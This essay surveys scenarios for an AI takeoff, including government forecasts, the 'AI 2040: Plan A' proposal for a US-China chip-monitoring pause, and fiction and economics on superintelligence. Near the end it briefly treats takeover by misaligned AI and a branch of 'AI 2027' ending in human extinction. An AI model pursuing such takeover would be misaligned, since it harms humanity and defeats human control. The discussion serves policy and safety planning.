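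GO-Science also gives each scenario a short outlook to 2040. Only one of the five scenarios has a takeoff by 2030, but the outlooks suggest that several others might have one by 2040. In Transformation Economy, where AI has replaced many office workers by 2030, the complete automation of AI research could still suddenly produce vastly superhuman systems. In Slow Burn, where progress slows after 2028, a later breakthrough could take institutions by surprise. GO-Science gives no probabilities, but a reader could easily treat one scenario in five as a 20 percent chance of a takeoff. For anyone planning for 2040, that estimate would leave out takeoffs that start after 2030.

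Another set comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios that run from stalled to accelerated progress. Like GO-Science's main narratives and the Centre's Plateau, they look no further than about 2030. Such a short horizon is suited to considering whether a takeoff will begin, but leaves little room to explore where it would lead.

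*Work/Technology 2050*, published in 2019 by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, describes three scenarios for 2050. In the first, countries adopt new technology unevenly and the world muddles through. The other two differ mainly in whether governments saw AGI coming. In the second scenario, they did not, and unemployment soars in the 2030s, with much of the world in political turmoil by 2050. In the third, governments anticipated AGI, phased in basic incomes and helped people work for themselves, which created a "self-actualization economy". Jerome Glenn, the network's co-founder, later wrote for the Imagining the Digital Future Center that the transition to such an economy would ideally have begun by 2040.

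These scenarios are most useful if AI reaches roughly human level and stays there for a while. They treat AGI mainly as a shock to employment that governments can handle well or badly. A superintelligence might raise the more basic question of whether human governments would still be making the decisions.

### Postponing it

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes a takeoff but has governments delay it. It describes what its six authors think should happen. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the United States and China make a deal that holds it back until 2040. Hamamoto (2026) outlines the plot in *What Is AI 2040?*.

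| Year | What happens in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the American election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to declare their AI chips and pause new training |
| 2030 | Research restarts in the open, under shared rules |
| 2032 | Output grows by about 50 percent in one year as robot production takes off |
| 2035 | AI matches the top human experts in every field, and developers pause |
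| 2040 | Developers carefully resume work towards superintelligence |

The two countries don't trust each other, so the deal relies on inspection. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, which lets the two governments control the supply of new ones. The governments find most of the existing chips through sales records and by locating the large data centres that hold them, then move the chips to licensed sites where each side can check what the other is doing. The project estimates that this would account for about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

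The delay lasts about a decade because a longer one would bring its own dangers. Arms control agreements often collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might achieve an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret training steadily cheaper.

Postponing a takeoff can also make it faster. In a July interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explained that the world would keep building data centres during the pause. Companies that broke the deal could then start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore has the two countries destroy the new data centres if the deal fails.

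Growth is very fast even in this supposedly slow world. Rodriguez and Cox put it at about 85 percent for 2032–33, and countries agree to cap their economic growth at one doubling a year. A reader of the project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is an average of 70 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, the same growth would take about 268 years.

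Other figures also differ between accounts of the scenario. According to Hamamoto, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 from a dividend on chips and robots, rising to about $1 million by 2035. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Rodriguez and Cox report that 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, while Hamamoto cites an employment rate of 17 percent in 2038. The project revised the scenario after releasing it, which may explain some of the differences. The project team is uncertain about the exact numbers and more confident that AI would transform the economy.

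The world of *AI 2040* breaks with past trends well before 2040. By 2032 at the latest, its economy is growing by more than 30 percent a year, the economists' threshold for explosive growth, and a few years later most people no longer work for a living. The deal postpones superintelligence but not the singularity, if "singularity" means change too fast and large for ordinary extrapolation. The weak-links argument gives reason to doubt that an economy could grow so fast. A reader who doubts it could still accept the rest of the plan, since inspections and a pause would work the same way in an economy growing by 10 percent a year.

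Readers can follow the story because AI stops at the level of the best human experts for five years. Another reason, according to Kokotajlo, is that even if AI systems think a hundred times as fast as people, society can't change that fast, because people still have to make up their own minds. He expects AI advisers to speed this up somewhat, and new political factions and ideologies to replace many of the present ones, but he doesn't predict what they will be. The scenario is therefore much more precise about robots and output than about what people will believe or argue about, even though politics would decide whether the deal survives.

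The scenario's authors don't expect its plan to happen. They give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Hamamoto, citing a supplement to the scenario, gives a range of 3 to 15 percent, compared with 25 to 50 percent for a race at nearly full speed. By these estimates, the scenario is a weak forecast of the world in 2035, though that matters less for a proposal.

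The dates are a more serious problem. The 2030 baseline was roughly lead author Thomas Larsen's even-odds date when the project began. Four months after the release, three of his five co-authors said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development. In the story, the president does not propose a deal until 2029. If AI automates AI research in 2027 and the takeoff lasts about a year, the takeoff will be over before negotiations begin.

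Moving every event two years earlier wouldn't solve this. Astral Codex Ten writes that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and the election that makes AI a national issue can't happen before 2028. In July, Kokotajlo already expected a faster schedule, with a median date of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. The case for a deal doesn't depend on the baseline, but governments would have to start much sooner than they do in the story, and with less public pressure.

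### Stopping short of it

A writer can avoid most of these difficulties by ending the story early. Kokotajlo did this in "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He had planned to go on until the story reached a singularity, human extinction or some other conclusion. He later admitted that he had lost his nerve, and *AI 2027* eventually supplied an ending.

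Writing a scenario year by year works well over a short horizon. The writer has to explain how each year leads to the next, and readers can check the predictions within a few years. People could therefore grade Kokotajlo's predictions later, and they found most of them impressive. But a mistake about one year carries over into the next, and reviewers found his predictions for the later years less accurate. If he had continued to 2035, the last chapters would have depended on more than a dozen successive guesses.

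The drawback is that the story ends just before the events that matter most. Someone making a fifteen-year plan in 2021 would have found nothing in it about the last ten of those years. A calm final chapter can also mislead readers into thinking the writer expects the calm to continue. Kokotajlo stopped because the next part was hard to write, not because he thought little would happen.

GO-Science's outlooks to 2040 are a reasonable compromise. The main narratives stop in 2030, and a few paragraphs then describe possible developments over the following decade, with a warning that outcomes become much more uncertain. A writer could treat a takeoff the same way, describing the years before it in detail and then briefly listing ways it might go, so that the level of detail matches how much the writer knows.

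### Describing the far side

Vernor Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel the singularity's effects. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that writers who tried to work out exactly what technology might do for us had begun to see "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future.

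Vinge had run into the difficulty of depicting superhuman intelligence in his own fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer makes it far more intelligent. He later tried a similar idea with a human being, but John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who had bought the first story, turned it down and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. A writer can describe a chimpanzee with roughly human intelligence, but has no model for a human whose intelligence has been raised by as much.

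His novels avoid this problem in different ways. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people pass through the centuries inside bubbles where time stands still, and come out to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. The survivors argue about whether it died out or turned into something greater, and the novel never settles the question. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) changes the laws of nature. Its galaxy is divided into zones, and superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost one, which leaves the rest of the galaxy to characters that readers can understand. The capability ceiling in *AI 2040* has a similar effect on the plot, but it is imposed by a treaty rather than by the laws of physics.

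Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through a takeoff, as machine intelligences take apart the planets of the inner solar system to build computers. These minds run an economy that ordinary people can neither compete in nor understand. Stross mostly shows them from outside, through family members trying to keep out of their way. He describes what the new minds do to the solar system but gives readers little idea of what it is like to be one of them.

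The most systematic attempt is a nonfiction book, *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. He imagines that engineers learn to scan human brains in enough detail to run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He calls these minds ems, short for emulations, and applies standard economics, physics and social science to ask how they would live.

In the argument about wages, an em can do a person's job, and anyone with the right hardware can copy it. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to run, someone can profit by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall close to that cost. Employers prefer the most productive workers, so most ems are copies of perhaps a thousand people. Humans can't compete for these jobs and have to live on their investments, which grow very quickly with the economy.

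Hanson derives the shape of em cities in a similar way. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. A signal takes at least 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York, a delay that people hardly notice but that would seem like 19 seconds to such an em. Ems that work together therefore crowd into a few dense cities. Hanson estimates that their economy might double about every month and that the era might last only a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to the ems.

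Hanson can give this much detail because he assumes that ems still think like people. In his account, nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, so human economics and psychology still apply. He gets past Vinge's wall by describing minds that are faster and more numerous than ours but not much wiser. He treats what comes after the ems as much harder to predict.

The assumption about timing now looks doubtful, because the systems that came close to automating AI research in 2026 were trained models, and nobody had emulated a human brain. Some of Hanson's reasoning still applies to trained models. They are also cheap to copy, so competition could push the price of their work down towards the cost of computing. His claims about em families, friendships and loyalties apply much less well, because they depend on minds that began as people.

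### What still constrains the story

Vinge's wall is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about life after a singularity, but it doesn't rule out every prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used chess to explain why. A weak player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move, since anyone who could do that would play equally well. In the same way, people might be able to predict the result of a superintelligence's actions without being able to predict the actions.

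The comparison works because everyone knows what a chess player is trying to achieve. A superintelligence's goals may be unknown, as in GO-Science's Take-Off, and then predicting that it will achieve them is of little help. Some constraints still apply whatever its goals are.

Physical limits are the most dependable of these. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every year, matching the maximum economic growth rate in *AI 2040*, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 13 years and the entire output of the Sun after about 44. An economy can produce more value from the same energy, so economic output could keep growing for longer. But a scenario can't be right if a civilization confined to the solar system doubles its energy use every year for a century, however intelligent its machines are.

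The speed of light rules out other scenarios. Signals would take hours to cross a mind spread across the solar system, so its parts would need to act largely on their own. In Stross's *Accelerando*, the posthuman minds stay close to their star because they would lose most of their fast connections by leaving. Such limits help predict where fast minds could live and how quickly they could expand, but are of little use in predicting what they would choose to do.

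Competition, when it exists, is a stronger basis for prediction. Astral Codex Ten compares two economies that start out equal, one growing by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent. After ten years the first would be about nine times as large. Countries, companies or AI systems that put growth first would therefore soon control most resources, even if the others wanted something different. This supports a fairly definite prediction that a world with many rivals and no agreement among them would increasingly resemble its fastest-growing members.

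The prediction fails if the competition ends. A single AI or government that controlled everything could choose to grow slowly, and rivals could agree to a common limit, as they do in *AI 2040*. Hanson's prediction of low wages has the same weakness, because a government that restricted copying could keep wages high. A writer has to decide whether several powers survive the takeoff before using economics to describe what follows it.

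The outcome of a takeoff depends on the starting conditions, including how many developers are close to the lead, who controls their systems, and what goals those systems have. Writers know more about these conditions than about anything that follows a takeoff, because they can study them in advance. The two endings of *AI 2027* begin with the same technology in the same month, but a committee makes a different choice in each, which leads to human extinction in one and survival in the other.

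Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has tried to quantify such differences. According to Hamamoto, he estimates a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts the deal with China from early 2029, and a 25 percent chance if it races. He puts the chance of a great future at 42 percent with the attempted deal and 10 percent with a race. Lifland has very little confidence in the exact numbers, and he helped write the plan that comes out best. But the estimates depend mainly on how much time people would have to make AI safe before it became too powerful to control, so he doesn't need to know how a superintelligence would think or what daily life would be like.
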